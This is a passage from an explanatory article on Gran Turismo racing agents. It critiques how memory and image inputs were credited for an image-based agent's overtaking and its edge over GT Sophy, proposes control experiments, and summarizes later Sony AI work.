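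But the experiment doesn't distinguish between using memory to estimate another car's speed and using it to remember a car that has left the view. Estimating speed takes more than one image, but two or three recent ones would be enough. Remembering a hidden car requires longer storage. Training an agent on a short stack of frames, with no recurrent layer, would separate the two uses. If it overtook as well as the full agent, the main benefit of memory would be estimating speed, and the claim about hidden opponents would lose much of its support.

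### Later work on the agents

Later work has focused on other questions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses language models to write reward functions for agents like GT Sophy. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) presents Lee and colleagues' agent as one of three current research directions and describes no newer Gran Turismo agent that drives from images. Sony AI's team did use the attribution method SHAP to find which car properties matter for GT Sophy. The drivetrain was among the most important, while weight poorly predicted how a car behaves in a race.

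Lee and colleagues wrote that the agent's advantage over GT Sophy in Tokyo "likely" came from judging gaps better, because images show which way an opponent's car is pointing and GT Sophy's data do not. Sony AI's 2026 article states this explanation more firmly, without a new experiment to support it. One could test the explanation without a saliency map by adding the opponents' orientation to GT Sophy's inputs, retraining it, and checking whether the other agent's advantage in Tokyo disappears.
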